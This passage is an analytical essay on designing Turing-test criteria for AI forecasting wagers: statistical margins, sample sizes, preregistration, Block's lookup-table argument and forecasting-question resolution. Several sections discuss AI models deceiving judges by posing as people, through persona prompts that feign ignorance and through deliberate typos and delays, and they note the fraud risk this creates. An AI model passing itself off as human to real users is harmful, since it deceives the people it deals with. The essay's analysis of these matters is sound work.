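In a three-party test, a machine that is indistinguishable from a person wins half of its games in the long run. To test whether a machine falls short of this, researchers often assume that its true win rate is 50% and calculate how often luck would produce a score at least as low as the one they observed. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, they call the score significantly below 50%. Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a machine passes unless its score is significantly below 50%.

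A smaller test is easier to pass. The machine needs only two wins in a test of ten games, but six in 20, 19 in 50, and 42 in 100. This gives a developer with a mediocre machine a reason to hold as few games as possible.

*Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports, published between 1992 and 1996, that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers made the mistake of claiming equivalence because they had found no significant difference. Only 23% of the reports used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

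*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* gives two reasons a study may miss a real difference. The sample may be too small, or the study may be unable to detect the difference at all, for example if judges guess without reading.

Jones and Bergen's ELIZA check guards against careless judging, but it is much weaker evidence that the sample was large enough. ELIZA won only 18% of its games with the students, so far below 50% that even a small sample would show the difference. A true win rate of 40% is much harder to distinguish from 50%. With 108 games, the number LLaMa played with the students, the difference would not be statistically significant about four times in ten.

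UC San Diego announced that LLaMa, which won 56% of its games, was "statistically indistinguishable" from the people it competed with. The 56% combines win rates of 45% among students and 65% among Prolific participants. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the average describes neither group well. A pass rule should specify whose verdicts count, or require the machine to pass separately in each group.

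### A margin fixed in advance

No test can prove that a machine's win rate is exactly 50%. *Through the looking glass*, an article on clinical trials, explains that proving exact equivalence would take an infinite sample, so researchers choose a non-inferiority margin instead. In a Turing test, this margin, d, is the largest shortfall from 50% that still counts as matching the human standard. With a margin of ten percentage points, the organisers must show that the machine's true win rate is above 40%.

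Under the usual rule, the machine passes unless the data show that it is worse, so a small sample helps the developer. A non-inferiority rule removes this advantage by reversing the burden of proof, so that the machine fails unless the data show that it is nearly as good.

For a test with a 5% risk of passing a machine whose true win rate is exactly at the margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that truly wins half its games, the number of games needed is about

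(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / d²

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% chance. The 0.25 is the variance of a single verdict when both outcomes are equally likely. Halving the margin quadruples the number of games, so a ten-point margin (d = 0.10) requires about 155 games and a five-point margin about 620.

These figures assume that the machine is as good as a person. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of formula to compare versions of language models, points out that the number of trials grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. If a machine's true win rate is 45%, a ten-point margin leaves five points to spare, so the organisers need about 620 games instead of 155.

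To apply the rule, the organisers calculate a lower bound for the true win rate, p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed win rate and n is the number of games. LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games with students, or 45.4%, so its lower bound is 45.4 − 7.9 = 37.5%. It fails because a ten-point margin requires a lower bound of at least 40%.

The table gives the same calculation for all eight results that Jones and Bergen's original criterion counts as passes.

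| Machine and judges | Wins | Win rate | Lower bound | Ten-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona, students | 74 of 107 | 69% | 62% | Passes |
| GPT-4.5 with persona, Prolific | 111 of 147 | 76% | 70% | Passes |
| LLaMa with persona, students | 49 of 108 | 45% | 37.5% | Fails |
| LLaMa with persona, Prolific | 90 of 139 | 65% | 58% | Passes |
| LLaMa without persona, Prolific | 33 of 70 | 47% | 37% | Fails |
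| GPT-4.5 without persona, Prolific | 32 of 76 | 42% | 33% | Fails |
| GPT-5 with persona, Prolific, 15 minutes | 89 of 150 | 59% | 53% | Passes |
| LLaMa with persona, Prolific, 15 minutes | 84 of 151 | 56% | 49% | Passes |

GPT-4.5 with its persona passes easily in both groups, so the main finding doesn't depend on the weaker criterion. All five results that pass with a ten-point margin would also pass with a five-point one. The Finnish experiment was too small for ChatGPT 5.2 to pass, since 16 wins in 33 decided games give a lower bound of 34%.

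LLaMa's failure with the students doesn't prove that it was worse than a person. Its true win rate could plausibly lie between 37.5% and about 53%, a range that includes both 40% and 50%. Even a perfect imitation would fail a test with a ten-point margin about a third of the time in 108 games. The result is therefore undecided, but a wager must be settled as a yes or a no. The specification should count an undecided result as "not passed" and let the organisers hold a larger test before the deadline.

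### Choosing the margin

A generous margin can let a weak machine pass, so the organisers have to set and justify the margin before the first game, as *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* recommends for medicine. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes the method for choosing a margin in the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance. Researchers cautiously estimate the standard treatment's benefit from earlier trials against a placebo. They then choose a margin that requires the new treatment to keep a meaningful part of that benefit, typically at least half.

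Organisers of a Turing test could use ELIZA as the placebo. It won 47 of 228 games (21%) across Jones and Bergen's three samples, and its true win rate was probably no higher than 26%. A person wins 50% of games against another person on average, so a person's advantage over ELIZA is probably at least 24 points. A machine that keeps half of this advantage can fall 12 points short of 50%. The ten-point margin is slightly stricter, and LLaMa's result with the students would narrowly fail both.

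People who disagree about the margin can still agree to report the tightest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can describe their own computation, does this instead of choosing a margin. For LLaMa's result with the students, the tightest margin is about 12.5 points. Reporting this figure lets readers apply their own standard, but a wager still needs one margin fixed beforehand.

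A machine can also be judged human too often to count as indistinguishable from a person. Rahimov and colleagues argue that, by the logic of the Turing test, a machine should never score above 50%, because a judge who can't tell two partners apart has no reason to prefer one of them. GPT-4.5's score of 73% means that judges noticed a difference between its conversations and people's but misread it. An equivalence test, which sets both a lower and an upper limit, would require the plausible range to lie entirely between 40% and 60%. None of the eight results in the table meets that requirement.

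The one-sided rule makes more sense for a prediction of human-level AI, because a machine isn't less capable if judges find it more convincing than a person. But a very high win rate should prompt the organisers to check whether the foils were lazy or the judges misinformed.

### Which standard to use

The 50% mark suits a three-party test because the judge knows that exactly one partner is human. The mark has no such basis in a two-party test. A trusting judge may label nearly everyone human and a suspicious one nearly everyone a machine, so a machine's score depends partly on the judge's general attitude.

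*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a two-party test in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. GPT-4 passed by either the 30% or the 50% standard. But it failed to match the human standard, because judges took real people for human significantly more often, 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen prefer the 50% standard, which they consider better justified than 30%, but they warn that a small study can produce a pass by failing to detect a real difference.

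Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, distinguishes absolute pass criteria, such as a fixed 50%, from relative ones, which compare the machine's score with a person's. Replying to Restrepo Echavarría's paper of the same title, he argues that its few sessions don't fully justify the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 failed. Whether he is right depends on the standard. A machine with a true win rate of 50% would win at most one of ten games only 1% of the time, so the result is good evidence that ChatGPT-4 fell short of a 50% standard. A machine with a true rate of 30% would do that badly 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out that ChatGPT-4 met a 30% standard.

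A relative standard needs more games because the human score must also be estimated. If people pass as human 67% of the time, a two-party test with a ten-point margin needs about 275 games with the machine and another 275 with people. A three-party test needs 155 in all, since each game compares the machine with a person.

The 1950 man-and-woman game also sets a relative standard, so it has the same difficulty. Temtsin and colleagues ran enough games to show that GPT-4-Turbo failed, but too few to have confirmed a pass. If men and machine both fooled about half of the judges, 37 games of each kind could support a margin no tighter than about 29 percentage points.

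| Standard | What the machine must do | How often judges can recognise a machine that only just passes |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast | Fool 30% of judges | 70% of the time |
| Chance, three-party test | Win 50% of games | 50%, the same as guessing |
| Human score, two-party test | Match people's score, 67% in the 2024 test | 33%, as often as they take a person for a machine |
| Man-and-woman game | Fool judges as often as the men do | Depends on how well the men act |
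| Barnett's question, with five foils | Make half of the judges name a foil as the impostor | 50%, when guessing would give 17% |

Barnett's rule has a lenient pass mark. With one machine and five foils, a judge who guesses names the machine one time in six, but the AI can still pass if the judges name it half the time, three times as often as by guessing. If the imitation were perfect and judges could only guess, it would pass 93% of the time with three judges and almost always with 20. His question is strict about the choice of judges and foils, which the lenient pass mark partly offsets. Someone who thinks "human level" means indistinguishable should require judges to take the machine for the human 50% of the time in a three-party test, less a stated margin.

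Turing's 30% threshold is even weaker when the sample is small. A program that fools a quarter of judges on average would fool at least ten out of 30, as Eugene Goostman did, about one time in five.

### Verdicts that go wrong together

All these calculations assume independent verdicts, but judges often make the same mistake for the same reason. In each trial of the wager, all three judges interview the same three foils, so dull foils help the computer with every judge. In the extreme case where the judges always agree, three verdicts are no more informative than one, and a computer with a 30% chance of fooling a judge passes 30% of its trials instead of 21.6%. With 20 judges who always agree, its chance of passing would also be 30%, compared with 4.8% with 20 independent judges.

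The trials may also be correlated. If the same judges and foils return and every trial ends the same way, requiring three passes protects against a lucky result no better than requiring one.

Collecting many verdicts from one judge causes a similar problem, because judges differ in how easily they are fooled. Suppose organisers get their 155 verdicts from 31 judges who play five games each. A correlation measures how similar one judge's verdicts are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than different judges' verdicts and 1 if they are always the same. With a correlation of 0.2, the 155 verdicts give only as much information as about 86 independent ones, so the organisers need 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many, or about 280.

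Turing's wording is also a reason to use many judges. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that Turing's "average interrogator" is an average of many people's judgments rather than a particular person. On this reading, a hundred verdicts from one gifted judge show how hard that judge is to fool, but almost nothing about the average.

Judges also became more accurate with practice in the public online test reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), which had 4,730 usable games. One version of GPT-4 passed as human in 43% of its games with first-time judges, but in only 31% of its games overall. The 43% figure comes from just 87 games, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A developer would still prefer a new judge for every game, while a sceptic would prefer practised judges.

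The simplest solution is to give all judges the same practice on other systems and count one verdict from each on the candidate. Jones and Bergen came close to this in their later five-minute, three-party tests, where each judge met a given model with its persona only once. If organisers can't find 155 qualified judges, they should calculate the lower bound by resampling the judges. A computer can repeatedly draw a new panel at random from the actual judges, keeping each judge's verdicts together, and record how much the win rate varies. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* handles related observations this way.

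### The first system to pass

Many predictions resolve on the first date when any AI passes. This rewards repeated attempts, because a single pass settles the question however many failures came before it. If developers test ten machines as weak as the one that passes a 20-judge test only 4.8% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. After 20 attempts it is 63%. With three judges per test, ten attempts give a 91% chance.

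Developers can make many attempts with one model by changing its prompt. In their 2023 experiment, Jones and Bergen tested 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings. The pass rates they list range from 5% to 50%. The best version passed as human in 49.7% of 855 games, so its score owed little to luck, but some of the others played only about 20 games. If 45 versions each had a true pass rate of 30% and played 20 games, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would reach 50%.

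For their 2024 test, Jones and Bergen took the prompt that had scored best in a search, adapted it slightly and tried it on new participants under a plan they had published beforehand. They didn't count the search score as the final result. They worked the same way in their three-party experiments. A prediction should also require that a candidate be tested separately from the search that found it.

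Preregistration means publishing the test plan before the first game. The plan should name the system, its instructions, the number of games and the pass rule. Preregistration stops organisers from adding games until the score looks good, or from choosing the most favourable of several analyses. It also makes failed attempts visible. Barnett's question resolves on the first credible report of a pass, and readers of that report could not know how many unpublished tests had failed before it. A prediction should therefore count only preregistered tests.

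The organisers can then limit the number of attempts and tighten the rule to match. If they allow ten attempts before the deadline and want a total risk of about 5% that a machine exactly at the margin passes, the risk per attempt must be only 0.5%. With a ten-point margin, this raises the number of games per attempt from 155 to about 290. Jones and Bergen made a similar adjustment for two models in the 15-minute experiment, halving the probabilities in the test against 50% so that a low score would more easily count as a failure.

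*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), in which AI models try to imitate one another and also act as judges, uses between 10 and 40 trials for each combination and doesn't adjust for multiple comparisons. That is acceptable in a survey of many models, where no single result is decisive. It would be too weak as a pass rule for a wager, since even 40 trials can support a margin of only about 20 points.

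An even better safeguard is a replication, in which the same system has to pass a second test with new judges and foils. A machine at the margin with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 0.25% chance of passing two independent ones. With ten such machines, the risk that at least one passes falls from 40% to 2.5%. A replication also catches problems that more games in the first test would miss, such as one unusually weak group of foils.

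Requiring a replication also makes a machine that truly matches people more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test, it will pass both only 64% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 215 games per test, and the machine then passes both 81% of the time. The two tests total 430 games, compared with 290 for a single test under the stricter limit.

The rules for a replication should also set its date and ensure that the system is still available. GPT-4.5 was unavailable for Jones and Bergen's longer experiment. A developer who wants a pass to count should agree to keep the exact system and its instructions available for, say, six months. If the replication succeeds within that time, the prediction should resolve to the date of the first test, even if the second comes after the deadline. Otherwise, someone who bet on 2029 could lose even though a machine passed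 that November, only because the organisers needed until February to find new judges.

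## What a pass would show, and what a failure would not

Suppose a machine passes a test with every safeguard discussed so far, including two-hour conversations, expert judges, 155 games and a replication. The verdicts alone would show only that these judges could not tell the machine from these people. To conclude that it is human-level AI, one must also assume that it would do as well on questions nobody asked, that it works out its answers instead of retrieving them, and that a machine that converses like a person can do most other intellectual work like a person.

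Philosophers have argued mostly about whether the machine works out its answers. They also use "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, as Block (1981) explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, rather than being cleverer than someone else. People who bet on AGI usually mean a wide range of abilities by the word. A ten-year-old can think but can't do most adults' jobs, so a machine could be intelligent in the philosophers' sense and still fall short of what those people predict.

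### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block thought human judges were a poor basis for defining intelligence. They may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one because it is cleverly built. To set this problem aside, he supposed that "sensible" replies could be defined without judges, and asked whether a machine that can reply sensibly to anything must be intelligent.

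Block's counterexample is a machine for a one-hour test. Its programmers list every conversation that someone could type within an hour and in which one side's contributions make sense. To keep the character consistent, they might write the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. It repeats the search after each new message. A tidier version stores a tree with one reply for each series of questions the judge might have asked.

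This machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever answer in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, though he may know nothing about chess strategy.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes the example, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But if Block is right, "intelligent" can't simply mean "able to pass", even if nobody could ever build the machine. Forecasters, though, need to know whether a real machine could pass this way by 2029.

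### Counting the conversations

Block's figures allow a rough count of possible hour-long conversations. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

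The tree is smaller because it branches only on the judge's sentences. It needs 10¹⁵ replies for the first question, 10³⁰ for the second and 10¹⁵ⁿ for question n. A judge in a typical five-minute game asks each partner about four questions, and the fourth alone would need 10⁶⁰ replies, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth.

Block answers that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, and that if matter were infinitely divisible, the recordings might fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, replies that physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, however finely its matter divides. The limit for the whole universe accessible to us is about 10¹²⁰ bits, and the tree would exceed it at the eighth question on Block's figures.

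Shieber does the calculation in characters. English carries about one bit of information per character, so questions with a total length of n characters can take about 2ⁿ different forms. A machine with B bits of storage therefore can't hold a separate reply to every possible series of questions once their total length exceeds log₂ B characters. The table applies this formula to several amounts of storage.

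| Storage | Bits | Longest questioning it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, at 16 bits per parameter | 6.5 × 10¹² | 43 characters |
| More than any existing computer | 10²⁵ | 83 characters |
| The accessible universe | 10¹²⁰ | 399 characters |
| Shieber's first, deliberately generous estimate for the universe | 10²⁰⁰ | 664 characters |
| The same estimate, a further 1,000 orders of magnitude higher | 10¹²⁰⁰ | 3,986 characters |

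Even the last figure is only about 800 words, or four minutes of speech. LLaMa, which won 56% of its games, couldn't store a reply to every possible 44-character opening message, and its judges could write up to 300 characters, so it wasn't looking up its answers in a complete table of conversations.

### Why the questions must be unpredictable

A machine doesn't need a complete table if the judge's questions are predictable. Shieber therefore combines the size limit with the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering random challenges.

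In his example, a prover claims that two huge drawings of points and lines show different networks. The verifier secretly picks one at random, redraws it with the points shuffled, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are the same, the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ, or 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds.

Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation. On this account, a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible series of questions. Suppose a judge tries k series chosen at random, each in its own conversation, and the machine replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. The chance that a machine without the general capacity would do this is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 16,000 for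 155. Repetition therefore makes a lucky pass very unlikely. It also provides evidence that the machine could reply sensibly to questions nobody asked, which a table of stored replies could do only with an impossible amount of storage.

The calculation assumes that the judge chooses at random from all possible questions, but real judges are far more predictable. If a judge has only ten likely questions at each turn, a program needs 10,000 replies to be ready for the fourth question, and a patient team could write them. A longer test makes this impractical, because with 100 likely questions at each turn, the program would need 100⁶⁰ = 10¹²⁰ replies for the sixtieth question.

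A program can avoid this growth by responding only to the latest question, in which case 100 stored replies will do for a conversation of any length. ELIZA worked much like this. It looked for keywords in the latest message, turned "you" into "I", and occasionally returned to an earlier remark. Ten questions whose answers depend on what the program has already said would defeat it more reliably than sixty unrelated ones. A long test therefore protects well against stored replies only if the judges ask follow-up questions.

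Shieber also points out that an interactive proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. Someone who reads the transcript can't tell whether the judge chose the questions freely or used ones the programmers had prepared. An arbiter who relies on a published report therefore needs evidence of how the judges chose their questions. Questioning can't expose a machine that secretly passes every message to a person, because the answers are a person's. The organisers therefore have to cut the machine off from outside help.

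### What the size argument leaves open

Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and accepts that another argument might still show that the test is insufficient. Block's paper contains two more examples that don't depend on an impossible amount of storage.

One machine that might pass is a hybrid that combines a few small trees of stored replies with tricks like ELIZA's. Block observes that people in a long test misread questions, get bored, ramble and complain about the test. A machine that only has to match them can do the same, so it needs far less than a perfect set of replies. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) excludes such machines from the philosophical debate by requiring the table to be exhaustive and not rely on vaguely imagined tricks. Organisers can't exclude them so easily, because developers may use any method,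 so they have to rely on judges who know the tricks and have time to look for them.

Block's other example is a computer that calculates the movement of every particle in a person's body and types whatever that person would have typed. It solves the same equations throughout, so a longer conversation doesn't require vastly more storage. Block argues that this machine is only calculating trajectories when it imitates a philosopher, not doing philosophy. According to Shieber, Block later conceded that he had overstated a similar claim about a robot controlled by a description of someone's psychology.

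Long tests, expert judges and repetition wouldn't expose the simulation. This matters if the prediction is about understanding or consciousness, but not if it is about capability. The simulation could do anything the person could do at a keyboard, including the person's job, so a forecaster who predicted a machine as capable as a person would have been right.

The philosopher James Moor, whose view Proudfoot discusses, treats a pass as good evidence of intelligence that later evidence can overturn. For example, we could change our minds if someone opened the machine and found a lookup table. This seems the right attitude for a forecaster, but it fits badly with a wager, because the loser will already have paid by the time we change our minds. That is another reason to require a replication before anyone declares a winner.

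### Passing because the judge expects little

Nobody can build Block's complete table, but developers already use one of his tricks. To the objection that a machine with recorded answers couldn't discuss the latest news, he replied that its programmers could make it imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard none for 25 years. This is another form of PARRY's trick, since a castaway has an excuse for not knowing the news.

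The preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) includes the persona prompt that raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points in three-party tests. The prompt describes a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't try very hard to seem human and has no "expansive world knowledge". Most replies should be shorter than five words. If the model obeyed, it wrote fewer than 20 words in a typical five-minute game, so the judge had very little text in which to find a mistake. The prompt in Jones and Bergen's earlier two-party test called for someone young, sassy and "pretty bad at math", and Temtsin and colleagues compare that persona with Eugene Goostman's teenage one.

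Jones and Bergen accept that style helped their models pass, since judges often cited it, but argue that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than a real person. They also see no point in dividing the credit between the model and the people who wrote the prompt, because a developer could train the model to behave the same way without one.

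They are right about the credit, and a specification should treat the model and its instructions as one system. Their other reply is weaker, because comparison with a real person exposes a machine only if that person shows something the machine can't match, and a student making small talk for four messages may not. The persona clearly mattered, since the same model lost most of its games without it.

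Repeating the test doesn't stop a machine from passing by posing as someone who wouldn't be expected to know the answers, because more games only give stronger evidence that the tactic works. Longer conversations help if judges insist on full answers. The best remedy is to recruit the human foils from a known group and choose judges with the same background. If they are all engineers, for example, the machine can't credibly claim to know nothing about engineering.

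A subtler kind of false pass, which needs no persona, can come from training for the test. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Campbell's law, which holds that people distort a measure once decisions depend on it. A machine built to pass may lack the quality the test was supposed to detect. A prize or a famous wager gives developers an incentive to train a model on thousands of practice interviews, which could improve its impersonation and nothing else. Expert judges make this harder, but developers can practise with experts too. It would be better to test a system built for general use and to limit preparation to a published set of instructions.

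### Standing in for a person

Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness and of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. They don't claim that their result proves intelligence. Turing may have thought intelligence was the main obstacle to seeming human, but computers have since become good at arithmetic and chess, and judges now look for personality and social ease.

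On this reading, a pass shows that a machine can stand in for a person in a particular situation. GPT-4.5 with its persona could stand in for a stranger in five minutes of online chat with a layperson. That ability already matters for fraud and for jobs that consist of short exchanges with customers. A pass under Barnett's conditions would show much more, because the machine would have stood in for an AI expert while other experts spent two hours trying to expose it.

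Neither pass would settle the dispute between the two people who met in 2030, because their system lost track of any project that lasted more than a week. A two-hour conversation can't test a week's work, even with more judges or repeated conversations. Judges can ask the machine how it would manage a project, but a good answer doesn't guarantee that it could manage one. People who can explain a job well can often do it, because they usually learned by doing it. A language model may have learned the explanation from text alone, so a good explanation is weaker evidence of competence in a language model than in a person.

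Longer tests, expert judges and repetition do not answer this objection, which is the most serious one for a prediction of human-level AI. Jones and Bergen say that no single test of intelligence could be decisive, and they recommend weighing the Turing test with other evidence.

### Failing for the wrong reasons

Turing offered his test as a sufficient condition for thinking, not a necessary one, so an intelligent machine can still fail. Some failures have more to do with the test's rules than with the machine's abilities.

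One cause of failure is too much ability. A system that translates a poem into six languages in two seconds reveals that it isn't human, so developers hide such strengths. Jones and Bergen delayed every reply by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character the model wrote and 0.03 for each character it had just received, and added a random pause to imitate thinking. A 20-character answer to a 40-character question took at least eight seconds. Hiding knowledge is harder, because the model has to estimate what an ordinary person wouldn't know about any subject the judge might raise.

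Commercial developers also train their systems not to pretend to be people. Before their experiment, Temtsin and colleagues asked the candidate chatbots whether they were bots and whether they were men or women, and excluded any that admitted to being a bot or avoided naming a gender. These systems failed because they wouldn't lie, which has nothing to do with how well they can reason.

Instructions can also cause a failure. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to make frequent human-style grammatical errors, but also to answer in formal language. Formal answers may well have sounded odd next to a student's chat. Nobody knows how well the model would have done with the internet-loving persona, so its failure with these instructions doesn't show that it was incapable of passing.

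A machine may also fail because it lacks information that it could easily have learned. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* gives an extreme example, in which the judge asks for a password that only members of the target group know. An excellent imitator fails, but succeeds perfectly if it is allowed to question a member of the group beforehand. Questions about local slang or campus gossip cause a similar problem. Organisers can reduce it by letting the machine talk before the test to people from the same group as the foils, but not to the foils themselves.

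A failure doesn't necessarily reveal a practical weakness. French's questions about cereal names, for example, can catch a machine without finding one. Expert judges and longer tests make this problem worse, because experts are better at recognising a harmless mechanical habit and a longer test gives them more time to notice it. Repeating the test confirms that judges can recognise the machine, but doesn't show whether the reason matters.

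To make a failure more informative, organisers could ask judges to write down how they identified the machine. A failure provides little evidence about the machine's ability if most judges cite its speed or knowledge, but a good deal if most cite contradictions and bad reasoning. These reports shouldn't change the result, because judges can't always explain their decisions.

A failure also doesn't show how close the machine came. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* objects that the test is all or nothing. Win rates partly answer this objection, though less well in long tests. Suppose again that judges always notice a giveaway and otherwise guess. Over the 88 replies of a two-hour conversation, a machine that gives itself away in one reply out of 30 wins only 2.5% of its games, and one that does so in one reply out of three wins practically none. The first machine gives itself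 away a tenth as often, but both nearly always lose. Over 11 replies, they would win 34% and 0.6%. If judges record when they first became sure, organisers can see this difference without shortening the test.

### The case against imitation

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argue that their field should stop trying to pass the test. They first object to its design, which counts finding no difference between the machine and the person as success. Psychology students learn early to avoid such experiments, because someone might have found a difference by looking harder or asking other questions. If judges can't tell the machine from the person, either the machine is intelligent or the judges weren't clever enough.

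A non-inferiority margin answers the statistical part of this objection, but no margin can show that the judges asked the right questions. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* makes the related point that indistinguishability is always relative to some judge, and that nobody can test a machine in every possible context. Expert judges are less likely to miss an obvious question, which weakens the objection but can't remove it.

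Hayes and Ford also object that the standard keeps moving. ELIZA impressed its first users, but by the time of the Loebner contests, judges recognised many programs at the first hint of ELIZA's style. Repeating the test in the same month doesn't solve this problem. A machine that would have passed easily in 2019 could fail in 2029 against judges who have spent years with chatbots. That failure would be fair if the prediction was that people couldn't tell the machine from a person, because the forecaster should have expected people to get better at telling the difference.

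A less convincing argument is that half of humanity would fail, because one player in each game must be judged a machine. When both players are people, one of them does have to lose, but this only means that the human standard is a 50% win rate.

Their main complaint is that, to win, a machine must constantly manage the impression it makes, hide its inhuman talents and lie. One Loebner winner deliberately mistyped words and then corrected them at human typing speed. They argue that researchers who adopt the test as a goal will build "an artificial con artist" and will have to disown useful programs because they aren't human enough.

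Hayes and Ford compare this with the history of flight. Early inventors copied feathers, beaks and flapping wings, but progress came when others treated lift, stability and control as separate engineering problems. Aeroplanes now fly faster and higher than any bird but can't land on a branch. They would fail a Turing test for flight, which would require them to pass for birds, but that wouldn't mean aviation had failed.

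The comparison is persuasive about the goals of AI research, though language models complicate it, since they became useful partly by learning to continue text that people had written. It is a weaker objection to using the test in a prediction, because a forecaster can use the test as a measure without asking anyone to build a machine to pass it. Someone could similarly bet on when an aircraft will land on a branch. The bet would be clear, but it would be a poor way to forecast the growth of air travel. If "human-level AI" means AI that matters economically, the test may be a poor measure for the same reason, because a system could change most people's work without ever passing for a person.

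### The dispute over retiring the test

Calls to abandon the test grew after language models began to pass the short version. Temtsin and colleagues cite two from 2025. In "AI language models killed the Turing test", published in *Nature*, Elizabeth Gibney asks whether the test even needs a replacement. In October, Paul Marks published "Why it's time to sunset the Turing test" in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. French had made a similar appeal in the same magazine in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), which recommended building computers that interact with people instead of imitating them.

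Temtsin and colleagues defended the test in August 2026. They argue that no earlier experiment had followed Turing's instructions, so nobody could legitimately say that a machine had passed or dismiss the test on that basis. They expect the test to remain central for years and suggest that it could help decide whether a system counts as AGI under a commercial contract.

GPT-4-Turbo failed the harder Turing test run by Temtsin and colleagues, which shows that the test can still be informative after models have passed five-minute versions. They suggest that the result may extend to other language models because progress has been incremental, but ChatGPT 5.2's nearly even split in the Finnish experiment makes this doubtful.

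Neither experiment bears on the objection that imitation is the wrong thing to measure. French made that objection when no machine could pass, and it would be just as strong if none ever did. Following Turing's instructions more closely, holding longer conversations, or using better judges doesn't answer it. It counts most heavily against the suggestion about contracts, because the parties presumably care about what a system can do, not whether it can pass for a person.

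Temtsin and colleagues have a better argument for keeping the test as a warning sign. A system that can pass for a human can deceive people for money or political influence, whether or not it is intelligent. For that purpose, imitation is the ability that matters, so the persona prompt is part of the danger rather than a flaw in the experiment.

Kurzweil and Kapor chose the Turing test for their wager knowing that people disagreed about what it measures, so the wager would stand even if researchers abandoned the test as a goal. Anyone writing a new prediction can avoid much of that dispute by naming the event exactly. "An AI will pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges by 2030" can be true or false whatever the reader thinks about imitation. "Human-level AI by 2030" is a much larger claim for the same test to support.

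## Who runs the test, who pays and who rules on the result

Somebody has to hold the test, enter a machine and announce the result. Otherwise, even a precisely worded prediction, such as "An AI will pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges by 2030", can go unresolved.

### Questions that outlived their test

The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* opened on 24 September 2021 and was due to run until March 2025. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 27 October 2021, when the contest had already ended. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the organisers last held it in 2019, without judges.

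"Ambiguous" was an odd word to use, since it was clear that nobody had won the medal. Until April 2023, Metaculus used it for every question that it couldn't settle. It now uses it only when nobody can establish what happened, and "annuls" a question if the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed. Today it would probably annul the Loebner question. Forecasters receive no score under either resolution.

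The question on weakly general AI also relies on the Loebner Prize, but it remained usable after the prize ended because it requires a test of the type that would win the silver medal, and anyone can hold such a test. Metaculus also tries to replace a defunct source with a working equivalent unless the question rules this out. The medal question had no equivalent source because only the Loebner organisers could award the medal.

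Anthony asked in *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* whether that year's pronoun-puzzle competition would bring significant progress. The 72 forecasters gave it a 33% chance, and the question also resolved as ambiguous.

In Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%. By December 2024 the question had closed to forecasts and was awaiting a result, though older Metaculus questions often closed well before their deadlines. A "no" could mean either that machines had failed the test or that nobody had held it. In another Metaculus question, 41 forecasters gave a median of 1.3 years between the silver test and the first AGI, but nobody can start counting those years until someone rules that a machine has passed the test.

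Sometimes the event happens but the required evidence never appears. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to comment for security reasons. The market resolved as if there had been no launch. Barnett's question could fail similarly, because it requires a published document and a company may have reasons not to publish one.

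### The session of 2029

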